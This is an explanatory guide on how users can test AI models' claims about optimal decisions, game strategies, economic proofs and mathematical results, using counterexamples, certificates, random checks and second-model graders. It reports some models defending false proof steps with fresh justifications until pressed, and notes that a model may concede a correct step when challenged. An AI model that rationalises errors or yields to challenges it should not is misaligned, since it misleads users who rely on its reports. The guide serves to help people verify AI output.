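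Outside zero-sum games, passing the check also proves less. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together. If both go to a concert, Ana gets 3 and Ben gets 2. If both go to a film, Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 3. If they go to different places, both get 0. Both going to the concert is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the film. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite 60% of the time, so they miss each other more often than not and average only 1.2 each. All three pass the check, but if Ana follows the concert equilibrium and Ben follows the film equilibrium, each has followed valid advice and both get nothing. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value and the players can combine strategies from different equilibria.

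*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had copies of the same model play such games without communicating. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. Several smaller models coordinated well when both players had to choose the same action, but came close to the worst possible result when they had to choose different ones. Two people trying to avoid the same traffic jam might therefore do badly if both ask the same small model.

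A game's only equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. In the usual prisoner's dilemma played once, both players defect at equilibrium and serve three years each, although they would have served one year each if both had cooperated. *GT-HarmBench* gave models 490 such games, showing them only the payoffs, and the vast majority of models chose the equilibrium. People disagree about whether a rational player should defect even against an exact copy of itself.

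With three or more players, an equilibrium means only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players who change their strategies together may leave the third much worse off, even in a zero-sum game, so the guarantee from the 2×2 example no longer holds. The payoff table also grows quickly. Six players with six actions each have 46,656 possible combinations of moves, and each combination needs a payoff for every player.

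Hidden information makes a strategy hard to check by hand. A poker strategy must give probabilities for every hand after every sequence of bets, and it must be the same in situations the player can't tell apart. Checking it means calculating an opponent's best reply, which requires working through the whole game tree without letting the opponent use cards they couldn't see. Software can do this for small games. But most of the 23 games that Shadarevian and colleagues left unsolved were too large to solve on one machine, and just sampling one of the hardest produced millions of distinct states. A user can test a chatbot's supposedly optimal strategy for a game of that size against strong players, but a good record would not prove that it is optimal.

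## Can a model say which decision is best?

The best decision is the one that scores highest on some measure, given some probabilities. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the standard method, which is to tabulate the available acts against the possible states of the world and calculate each act's expected utility. A model can do this arithmetic correctly but use a measure the user doesn't care about or probabilities it made up. In a few cases, philosophers also disagree about which probabilities to use.

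### One bet, several best stakes

Suppose you have $100 and can bet ten times. Each time, you have a 60% chance of winning the amount you stake and a 40% chance of losing it. How much of your money should you stake each round?

If you want the highest average wealth, you should stake everything. Staking a fraction f of your money multiplies it by 1 + f if you win and by 1 − f if you lose, so the average multiplier is

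0.6 × (1 + f) + 0.4 × (1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

Average wealth is largest when f = 1. It then grows by 20% a round and reaches about $619 after ten rounds. But a single loss leaves you with nothing, and the chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The average is high only because someone who wins all ten has $102,400.

The stake that gives the fastest long-run growth is much smaller. Over many rounds you win about 60% of the time, so if you stake a fraction f of your money each round, it grows by a typical factor of (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4 per round. By calculus, this is largest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Staking 20% each round grows your money by about 2% a round. Investors call this rule the Kelly criterion.

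| Stake each round | Average after ten rounds | Median after ten rounds | Chance of ending below $100 | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 20% | $148 | $122 | 37% | 2.0% |
| 40% | $216 | $98 | 62% | −0.2% |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | 99.4% | total loss |

One model could correctly prove that staking 100% is optimal, and another that staking 20% is, but neither stake is right for everyone. Someone who must pay a debt of $800 after three rounds can get the money only by staking everything each round, which works 21.6% of the time. Staking 20% each round would produce at most $173.

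Expected utility can represent these different aims, but someone has to choose the utilities. A person who values every doubling of wealth equally, whether from $100 to $200 or from $1 million to $2 million, maximises expected utility by staking 20%. A person who is more afraid of losses should stake less.

The answer also depends on the 60% chance of winning, which the proof that a 20% stake is optimal takes as given. If the true chance is 55%, a 20% stake produces almost no long-run growth, and the growth-maximising stake is only 10%. If the bet is actually fair, staking 20% shrinks your money by about 2% a round in the long run.

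### Newcomb's problem

People can agree on the objective and all the stated numbers and still disagree about what to do. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a version with exact figures. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

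Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box. If you take one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and put the million there. If you take both, there is only a 1% chance. The expected amounts are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

In causal decision theory, you judge a choice only by what it can bring about. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and your choice can't change that. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so taking both is better by $1,000 either way.

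Both arguments look valid, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) presents their conflict as the source of the apparent paradox. The arguments rely on different ideas of what it means for a state of the world to be independent of a choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. Without this rule, a student could argue that studying for an exam is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her argument is wrong because studying affects whether she passes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about the contents of the box but does not affect them, so a causal theorist treats the contents as independent of the choice and an evidential theorist does not.

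Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box tend to end up much richer, and ask two-boxers, "why ain'cha rich?" Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, replies that this success doesn't generalise to other problems, so it does not vindicate evidential decision theory.

The smoking lesion case seems to count against evidential theory. Suppose a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking would gain nothing by quitting, since quitting can't remove the lesion. A simple evidential calculation still favors quitting, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Some evidential theorists dispute this, arguing for example that a smoker who has already noticed the urge to smoke may learn nothing more about the lesion from giving in to it.

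Philosophers have not settled the question. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among 100 philosophers of language, 47% would take both boxes and 25% would take only one. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) names Arif Ahmed as a defender of evidential theory, and David Lewis and James Joyce as defenders of causal theory. It also challenges anyone who thinks the puzzle refutes evidential approaches to describe a complete case, including how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities the puzzle requires.

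A model can prove that, with these numbers, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box or that causal decision theory recommends taking two. Neither result proves that you should follow the recommendation, because that would also require a proof that the theory is correct. Checking the calculation in Lean wouldn't help, since the theory would be one of the assumptions. The claim "the optimal choice is one box" is therefore incomplete unless it names the theory.

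### What models answer

The models people have asked overwhelmingly take one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* describes an informal 2025 test in which models including o4-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so with web search turned off. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, whose title also refers to two other puzzles, reported the same answer from seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.

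The 2026 post also summarises a more systematic study from December 2024 by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. They found that models with better general capabilities, and models that reasoned better about decision theory, were more likely to take one box. This doesn't show that taking one box is correct. The post suggests several other explanations. For example, the models may have learned to favour one box from the opinions of people who write about decision theory online, or from the preferences of people who rated the models' answers during training.

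The models were then asked whether they would change their answer if the million were only $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, but the other models that answered did not. With a 99% accurate predictor, one box now has an evidential expected value of about $991, against $1,010 for two, so evidential and causal decision theory agree on two boxes. One box is better on the evidential calculation only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. The question didn't state an accuracy, and Claude's reply seems to have assumed a perfect predictor. Grok 4's choice of one box is harder to justify, because it had calculated about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, the same as DeepSeek.

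Nearly all the models were also confident that they would smoke in the lesion problem. This combination fits functional decision theory, a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is used, including inside a predictor's model of you. It doesn't fit causal theory or the simple version of evidential theory. However, the author asked the questions by hand, mostly once per model, and calls the test an exploration. The models may have repeated familiar answers to famous puzzles without following any one theory.

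DTBench, a larger test, measures skill separately from opinion. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes its 407 multiple-choice questions with right answers, which cover situations where someone can predict an agent's behaviour or where the agent deals with near copies of itself. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%.

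Another 130 questions ask for the model's attitude and have no objectively correct answer, so they don't count towards the score. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example in which two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. If both will almost certainly do the same thing, evidential theory recommends cooperating, while causal theory recommends defecting because one copy's choice can't affect the other's. A score of 98% is good evidence that a model can solve problems of this kind when they have a right answer, but it is no evidence that the model has chosen the right theory.

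### Errors in published economic theory

Economists prove theorems about people who choose rationally under stated assumptions. A model might be able to help a reader check whether a theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, gave models four published papers with known errors. He had helped to find or correct each error, so he knew what a good answer should include.

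He tried Gemini, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all four papers, asking about the key result and then challenging the reply if necessary. These were their first replies:

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Proof sound | Result correct | Result correct, with lesser gaps in the proof |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Proof sound | Proof essentially correct, but one step not fully justified | Found the error |
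| Miao and Wang (2018) | Accepted the paper's claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Proof sound | Proof correct | Found key gaps |

Kocherlakota's proof wrongly assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. But the sequence sin(√t), for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, swings between −1 and 1 forever in steps that shrink toward zero. Gemini first defended the false assumption and gave this counterexample only after Toda described the kind of sequence that would disprove it. ChatGPT Pro found a similar counterexample without help and then proved the original result correctly. Toda thinks its proof is more elegant than the published correction, which he co-wrote.

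The paper by Tirole, a Nobel laureate, was harder. In one proof, Tirole argued that because a quantity shrinks to zero, interest rates must approach a particular level. The proof did not rule out an economy in which capital dwindles away and interest rates rise without limit. Every model initially endorsed the result. ChatGPT Pro identified the gap once Toda asked why that step followed, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Claude acknowledged the gap after a few challenges, but its counterexample broke one of the paper's assumptions. Gemini kept producing new justifications and acknowledged the gap only when Toda uploaded the published correction.

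Toda also tried Refine, a paid reviewing service, on Tirole's paper. Its initial $50 report missed the error, but its chat function later accepted the objection and built a counterexample. The free version of ChatGPT made basic mathematical mistakes.

The dispute over Miao and Wang's paper is partly about the meaning of "bubble". They split a stock's price into two parts and call one of them a bubble. Under the standard definition, a bubble is the amount by which a price exceeds the present value of the dividends, and Toda and a co-author argue that the model contains none. Miao and Wang have published a reply. As with an "optimal" bet, a reader can accept the mathematics and still be misled by the name. Toda's prompt pointed to the standard definition, so the language models that rejected the claim had some help.

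In Toda's tests, no model located the error in Tirole's paper without substantial human guidance. His abstract says the same of every true error, but he reports that ChatGPT Pro identified the problems in two other proofs from the first prompt. It may have seen the corrections to those papers during training, since they appeared in 2020 and 2023. Prior exposure is less likely to have affected the Tirole test, because the correction appeared in a journal in May 2026, the same month as the test, and Toda turned off ChatGPT Pro's memory and web search. A working paper had been online since July 2025, but ChatGPT Pro's counterexample differed from the published one.

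All four papers contained errors, so the experiment can't show how often the models would have objected to correct proofs. It also can't show that a model's admission of a mistake is reliable, because Toda's challenges were nearly all sound. A model might also admit a mistake when a user challenges a correct step. Toda concludes that a competent person working with ChatGPT Pro would probably do better than a typical referee, who in his experience often does not read the proofs. Someone who can't tell which step to question would be in a much weaker position.

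### Three ways to check new theory

Koren, whose pair of models caught three of its own false claims, compared that pair with two other methods on the same problem. He started from a published formula that adjusts university grades for course difficulty, and asked the models to design payments or charges that would stop students and teachers from gaming the grades. Claude Opus 4.8 did the main work in all three methods.

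In the first method, Claude wrote a single proof and had to show every step, avoid phrases such as "clearly", and separate proved claims from conjectures. It designed a scheme that rewards students, for example with tuition credits, for enrolling in courses that make everyone's grades easier to compare. It correctly warned that the scheme would run at a loss. But nothing outside the model checked the proof, and there were no numerical tests.

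In the second method, Claude and Codex worked as a pair to design payments to teachers, and simulations tested some of the claims that had not been refuted. Claude first claimed that its adjusted grades would remove the incentive to pick easy courses in every possible set of results, but Codex built a small counterexample in which they did so only on average. Claude also claimed that the payments would balance, which was impossible under the conditions it had set. Its third false claim was that the adjustment had to be calculated in a special way, when the ordinary way already had the desired property.

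The third method organised the work like a research team, with separate agents for reading the literature, proving, coding and reviewing. The agents had to mark every unproved step, and the reviewer could reject a result. It restricted one claim after finding a counterexample and rejected the peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. The resulting document contained a set of rules that need no money, but its list of unfinished steps made it the messiest of the three.

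None of the methods produced the exact type of scheme Koren asked for, which he thinks may not exist. His prompt also left open whether to influence students or teachers, what to reward them with, and what would count as efficient, and these choices varied by method. Three polished papers could therefore each claim a good solution to a different problem. None of the checks tested whether real students and teachers would behave as assumed in the model.

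The first and third methods independently produced the same formula for how much one enrolment or one grade affects the accuracy of everyone else's. Koren treats this as some evidence that the formula is right, but both methods used Claude, so they could share a mistake.

### What to ask about a recommendation

You can question a recommendation without following the mathematics. You can first ask, "What are you maximising, and what happens to me if things go badly?" An honest answer about the repeated bet would include the 99.4% chance of losing everything. You can then ask for a recommendation with a different aim, such as keeping at least half your money.

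The next question to ask the model is, "Where does each probability come from, and at what value would your advice change?" Suppose a $60 warranty covers a $600 repair. On average, it saves money only if the chance of needing the repair is above 10%. A model that assumes 12% will recommend the warranty and one that assumes 8% will advise against it, both with correct arithmetic. If you have no idea which estimate is closer, you still don't know whether the warranty would save money on average.

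Another useful question is "What did you assume that I didn't tell you?" *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tested whether small models can recognise that a decision is missing information, such as a cost. Models trained to do this learned to name what was missing, but became worse at decisions where nothing was missing. The researchers therefore used two models. The first names the missing cost or, if nothing is missing, passes the case to the second, which makes the decision. An ordinary chatbot may not have a separate check for missing information, so the user has to ask.

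Finally, you can ask the model whether the choice would cause the better outcome or whether people who choose it just tend to have better outcomes. For example, people who pay for financial advice may retire richer because richer people can afford advisers. If the model answers that your choice is evidence of something the choice can't affect, you can ask what causal and evidential decision theory would each recommend. If they recommend the same choice, you don't need to know which theory is right.

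## What can a user test without following the proof?

Even if you can't follow a proof, you can often test its conclusion with arithmetic or a short program. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, however good the proof looked. If every case you try passes, the claim could still fail in one you haven't tried.

### Trying small cases

A claim can pass many tests in a row and still be false. The formula n² + n + 41, from the earlier false proof about primes, gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41², which is not prime.

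The choice of cases matters as well as their number. The formula gives a non-prime for 14 of the hundred values of n from 0 to 99. Ten different values picked at random from that range would expose the false claim about 80% of the time, while the first ten never would. Picking awkward cases, such as zero, one, negative numbers, fractions and ties, also helps. Here n = 41 is an obvious choice, because every term is then a multiple of 41.

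If a rule passes 300 random tests, that is good evidence that it rarely fails in the range you drew them from, because a rule that fails in 1% of cases would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. That may be enough for a spreadsheet formula, but it doesn't prove that the rule always holds.

Simple cases refute many research conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, a model reviewed the counterexamples from the first two rounds of attempts, and a model labelled about 60% of those that passed "off-the-shelf", meaning they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. A user won't have that list, but can ask the model for one and try each item.

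You can also test a single line of a proof by putting numbers into it. In *Large Language Models in Math* (2025), the mathematician Aaron Pixton describes a proof about an even number n that casually added "Since n/2 is odd". Trying n = 4 exposes the error, because 4/2 is 2, which is even. Pixton says language models often make unannounced assumptions of this kind.

A case that fails shows that the claim is false as worded, provided the arithmetic is right and the case meets all the claim's conditions, so both are worth rechecking first. A small correction may still fix the claim. Some of the counterexamples in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* came with a list of such corrections. A corrected claim is a new claim, so it needs its own tests.

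### Searching by program

A program can try far more cases than a person can. An earlier example was the false claim that if die A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. There are only 1,680 ways to split the numbers 1 to 9 among three dice, with three numbers on each, so a short program can try them all in a moment and find dice that refute the claim.

When a claim covers a finite number of cases, a program can prove it by checking them all, provided the program is correct. For example, a program can check every possible reply in the game with 20 matches and confirm that the second player can always win, but this would not prove anything about the game with 21. If a claim covers infinitely many cases, a search that finds no counterexample shows only that there is none among the cases it checked.

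### Putting the answer back

You can check a claimed solution by substituting it into the original problem. This shows whether the solution is correct, but not whether there are others. For example, if a model says that the solution of x² = 5x is x = 5, substituting 5 gives 25 on both sides, but x = 0 also works.

You can check many practical answers by trying them out. Suppose a model says that a $10,000 loan at 1% interest a month can be repaid in twelve monthly payments of $933.33. You can test this without the loan payment formula by adding 1% to the balance each month in a spreadsheet and then subtracting the payment. After twelve months the balance is about −$569, so the payment is too high. With payments of $888.49, the balance ends within a few cents of zero.

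### Simulating

A user can test a claim about chances or averages with a program that simulates the situation thousands of times. Suppose the claim is that someone who stakes 20% of their money on each of the ten bets described earlier has a 37% chance of ending with less than they started with. In 10,000 simulated runs, the share that end with a loss should be within about one percentage point of 37%. If it is 45%, either the claim or the simulation is wrong.

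A simulation can easily miss rare events. Of the people who stake everything on each of the ten bets, only about one in 165 finishes with any money. In about 55% of simulations of 100 such people, everyone would go broke, and the average would be $0 instead of $619. You also can't use a simulation to check whether the chance of winning each bet is really 60%, because you supplied that number.

### Random tests with a known error rate

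Forty primes in a row prove little partly because we don't know in advance how often a false claim of that kind would fail a test. For some results, mathematicians have proved how often a wrong answer fails. One example is the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for checking products of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

To multiply a matrix by a column of numbers, you multiply each row's entries by the matching numbers in the column and add the results. To multiply two matrices, you do this for every column of the second one. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices A and B and gives the answer C:

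- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The last entry of C is wrong and should be 50. A user can find the error with Freivalds' test, without working out the whole product. The user tosses a coin for each column of B, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, to get a random column r. They then multiply B by r, and multiply A by the result. If C is correct, C times r gives the same numbers.

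| Random column r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Finds the error |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Finds the error |

A trial misses an error at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. If the coin for a wrong entry's column in C is tossed last, the other coins have already fixed the rest of the calculation for that row. Changing the last coin from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero for both values, and at least one of them exposes the error.

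If you run 20 independent trials, the chance that all of them miss an error is at most 0.5^20, or about one in 1,050,000. A correct product of whole-number matrices never fails, so a single failure proves that the product is wrong. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, 20 trials take at most 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes a billion.

You can test algebra in a similar way. If a model claims that two polynomials are equal, you can replace the letters with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and check whether the results match. If the polynomials are different and neither contains a term with a total power above 10, the chance of a match is at most ten in a million.

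For both tests, the random numbers should come from coin flips or a program, drawn after the model has given its answer. Models are poor at choosing randomly, as the experiments with mixed strategies showed.

### Answers that come with a certificate

Some answers are easy to verify if the model supplies a little extra information. To check a model's answer that 8,051 is not prime, you would have to search for a factor, unless the model also gives the factorization 83 × 97, which you can check by multiplying.

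McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying Algorithms*, call an algorithm certifying if it gives an easily checked proof with each output. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a program outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, with the certificate 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. You can check that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. You don't need to know how the program found the 4 and the 5, or why such numbers always exist.

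McConnell and colleagues recount how two of them came to favour this approach. Their software library, LEDA, included a program that decided whether a network could be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing, with no crossings, of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way. The program's method was known to be correct, but the programmer had made a mistake. The program already supplied a drawing plan with every "yes". They later changed it so that every "no" came with a part of the network that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

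A failed certificate is enough reason to reject the answer, but it doesn't prove the answer false, because the error may be only in the certificate. A certificate is useful only if you understand why it settles the question, so you may also need to ask the model for a short argument explaining this.

A certificate that something is the largest or smallest possible usually has two parts. Suppose four workers can each take one job. Ana, Ben and Cy can do only jobs 1 and 2, while Dee can do any job, and a model's answer is that at most three can work at once. The first part is an assignment that achieves three, such as Ana on job 1, Ben on job 2 and Dee on job 3. The second part is a reason four is impossible, which here is that Ana, Ben and Cy have only two jobs between them. The lower and upper bounds match, so three is the maximum. The check for exploitability in a zero-sum game works the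 same way.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture shows how much easier a certificate can be to check than a proof. It is about rules that use only polynomial formulas to move every point in space to a new position. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a rule stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can move every point back. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed to have proved it, but each proof contained a subtle error.

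In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full. It moves the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The rule sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Anyone comfortable with fractions can check the other eight coordinates. The rule can't be undone by another rule, because that rule would have to send one point back to three places.

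A user also needs to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some calculus or free algebra software but no knowledge of how the model found the formulas. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman confirmed the counterexample.

The counterexample refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional version open. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) notes that the mathematician Moh verified that version for all polynomials of degree up to 100. Nobody knows whether there is a counterexample among the infinitely many higher degrees.

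### Asking again

Many results have no certificate and are hard to test on examples, but you can still ask the same question in a fresh conversation. If the question has only one right answer and you get two different ones, at least one is wrong, but agreement is much harder to interpret.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, that members of a graduate computing course had collected by putting each question to a model 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets of 50 answers. That answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Agreement was a better guide to correctness on AIME problems, perhaps because independent mistakes are less likely to coincide when there are 1,000 possible answers instead of four.

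Models newer than GPT-4.1 get more answers right, but their wrong answers could agree for the same reason. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the GPT-4.1 data and simulated a model that answered independently each time but tended towards the same wrong answers to each question. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement among wrong results on the science questions and 59–78% on the AIME. If a model tends towards one wrong answer to a question, asking it another 50 times will mostly produce that answer again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement is "graded evidence" that an answer is right but does not certify it.

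Asking the model to check its proof in a fresh conversation is better than asking "Are you sure?" in the old one. According to *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs, a model tends to accept its own flawed arguments when it checks them in the conversation where it wrote them. The system's developers first tried having the same model write and check proofs in separate calls, but it still often missed subtle flaws.

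In a fresh conversation, a user can ask "Is this true or false?" instead of "Prove this", so that the question doesn't reveal the answer they hope for. They can also ask for a proof of the opposite in another conversation. The opposite of "this always works" is "this sometimes fails", not "this never works".

In the earlier example, where half of your conjectures are true, a proof from a model that "proves" 28% of false statements raised the chance that a conjecture is true to 71%. If you also ask the model to prove the opposite and it offers no proof, the chance rises to 86%. If it "proves" both, the chance returns to 50%. For a model that "proves" 62% of false statements, getting a proof of the conjecture but not of its opposite raises the chance only to 59%. The figures that combine two replies assume that the replies are independent, which is optimistic when they come from the same model.

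A user can also compare what the model proved with the original question. The MathArena test with false statements includes this step. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the judge's instructions, which are to extract the exact statement proved and look for concepts redefined or assumptions added halfway through. A user can ask the model to state in one sentence exactly what it proved, with every condition, and compare that with the question. The model's summary may be inaccurate, but a difference is a clear warning.

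### When the model writes the test

Most people who can't follow a proof will also ask the model to write the test program. The program may then contain the same mistake as the answer. For example, if the model misreads "at least three" as "more than three", its formula and the program may both leave out the case of exactly three, and every test will pass.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in ordinary programming. They collected faulty programs written by five models, leaving out those with the most obvious faults, and had the same models write tests. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty program, caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

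Even the better tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the task description alone and 7,789 when it saw the program and had to question its own tests, but the larger set caught fewer faults. The study didn't cover mathematical claims, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, passing a thousand tests is weak evidence for an answer if the model chose the tests after writing it.

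A test can also fail because its expected result is wrong. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found many such tests among those it ran on programs from a standard collection. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the case by hand before you reject the answer.

You can give the fresh conversation the original question without the proposed answer or proof. You can also work out a few expected results yourself, as Pixton does when he compares a model's code with small examples he has already done by hand. Another test is to run the program on a claim you know to be false. A program that searches for exceptions to "n² + n + 41 is always prime" should report n = 40, and if it reports nothing up to n = 100, it doesn't work.

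### What to ask for

How you phrase a request can determine whether you can check the reply. The question "Is there a timetable without clashes?" may get only a "yes", so it is better to ask for the timetable itself, which you can inspect. If the answer is "no", you can ask for a short reason that you can check yourself, like the one about Ana, Ben and Cy.

| Type of result | What to ask for | Test | What a pass leaves open |
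|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of an equation | The values | Substitute them into the original equation | Whether there are other solutions |
| Claim that something always holds | The exact statement, with all its conditions | Awkward cases, random cases and a search by program | Every case you didn't try |
| Claim about a limited number of cases | A program that tries them all | Run it, and also run it on a claim you know is false | Mistakes in the program |
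| Probability or average | The rules of the situation, step by step | Simulation | Small errors, rare events and made-up inputs |
| Matrix product | Both matrices and the product | 20 trials of Freivalds' test | A chance below one in a million of missing an error |
| Factorisation | The factors | Multiply them | Whether the factors are prime |
| Counterexample | The example itself | Check that it meets the conditions and breaks the claim | Whether a corrected claim is true |
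| Largest or smallest possible value | An example that reaches it and a reason why nothing can beat it | Check both parts | Whether the model had the right constraints |
| Optimal strategies in a two-player zero-sum game | The payoff table and both strategies | Check that exploitability is zero | Whether the payoffs are right |
| Proof of a claim you can't test on examples | The exact statement proved, and an attempt to prove the opposite in a fresh conversation | Compare the statement with your question, and see whether the model "proves" both sides | Most of the doubt, unless there is also a formal proof |

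## Does a second model catch the errors?

If a result has no certificate and no small cases to try, you can still have another model check the proof. Model graders catch many wrong proofs but also pass many, so how far you can trust a pass depends on the grader's error rates and on how hard the problem is.

### How a model grades a proof

The simplest method is to have the grader read the problem and the whole proof, then give a single verdict, either "right" or "wrong" or a mark. This takes little compute, but it doesn't force the model to work through every line.

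A step-by-step grader splits a proof into deductions and has to justify each one before accepting the proof. In the false proof about dice, line 2 presented a false claim as "a standard fact". A step-by-step grader has to prove that claim or find a source for it, a check that a grader giving a single verdict can skip.

A panel combines several verdicts, from different models or from repeated runs of one model, and the rule for combining them strongly affects its error rates. Suppose each of three graders passes 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. If two votes out of three are enough, the panel passes 97% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If all three must agree, it passes 73% of correct proofs and fewer than 1% of wrong ones.

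An adversarial reader is told to refute the proof. Codex had this role in the pair that Koren tested on grading schemes. He argues that verification must come from a source "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". But such a reader may also report faults that don't exist, and somebody has to check for these and reject them, as Koren did.

### What a pass is worth

If a grader passes 90% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones, then from 1,000 proofs, half of them right, it passes 450 right proofs and 100 wrong ones. A proof that passes therefore has an 82% chance of being right. A second grader with the same error rates and independent mistakes would pass 405 of those 450 and 20 of those 100, so a proof that passes both graders has a 95% chance of being right. If the second grader makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 550 proofs and the chance stays at 82%.

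Two real graders probably fall in between. If the second one passes 60% of the wrong proofs that the first one passed, a proof that passes both has an 87% chance of being correct.

On a very hard problem, perhaps only 5% of a model's proofs are right. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader then passes 45 right ones and 190 wrong ones, so a proof that passes has only a 19% chance of being right.

| Verdicts | Half the proofs are right | 5% of the proofs are right |
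|---|---|---|
| One pass | 82% | 19% |
| Two passes, independent mistakes | 95% | 52% |
| Two passes, partly shared mistakes | 87% | 26% |
| Two passes, identical mistakes | 82% | 19% |

A user who sees two passes can't tell from the replies which of the last three rows applies.

### Seven graders against human experts

*QEDBENCH* measured how often language models disagree with experts when grading proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 late undergraduate or early graduate problems. Mathematicians and computer scientists with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or higher counting as a pass. They passed 67.7% of the proofs. Language models also marked the proofs, in seven separate runs.

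The study's main text gives the false acceptance rate for three of the graders, but the false rejection rate only for DeepSeek-V3. The other two false rejection rates used for this table are derived from the graders' overall pass rates.

| Grader | Right proofs that pass | Wrong proofs that pass | Chance that a passing proof is right | The same if only 5% of proofs were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
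| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 91% | 38.0% | 83% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.7% | 39.6% | 82% | 10% |
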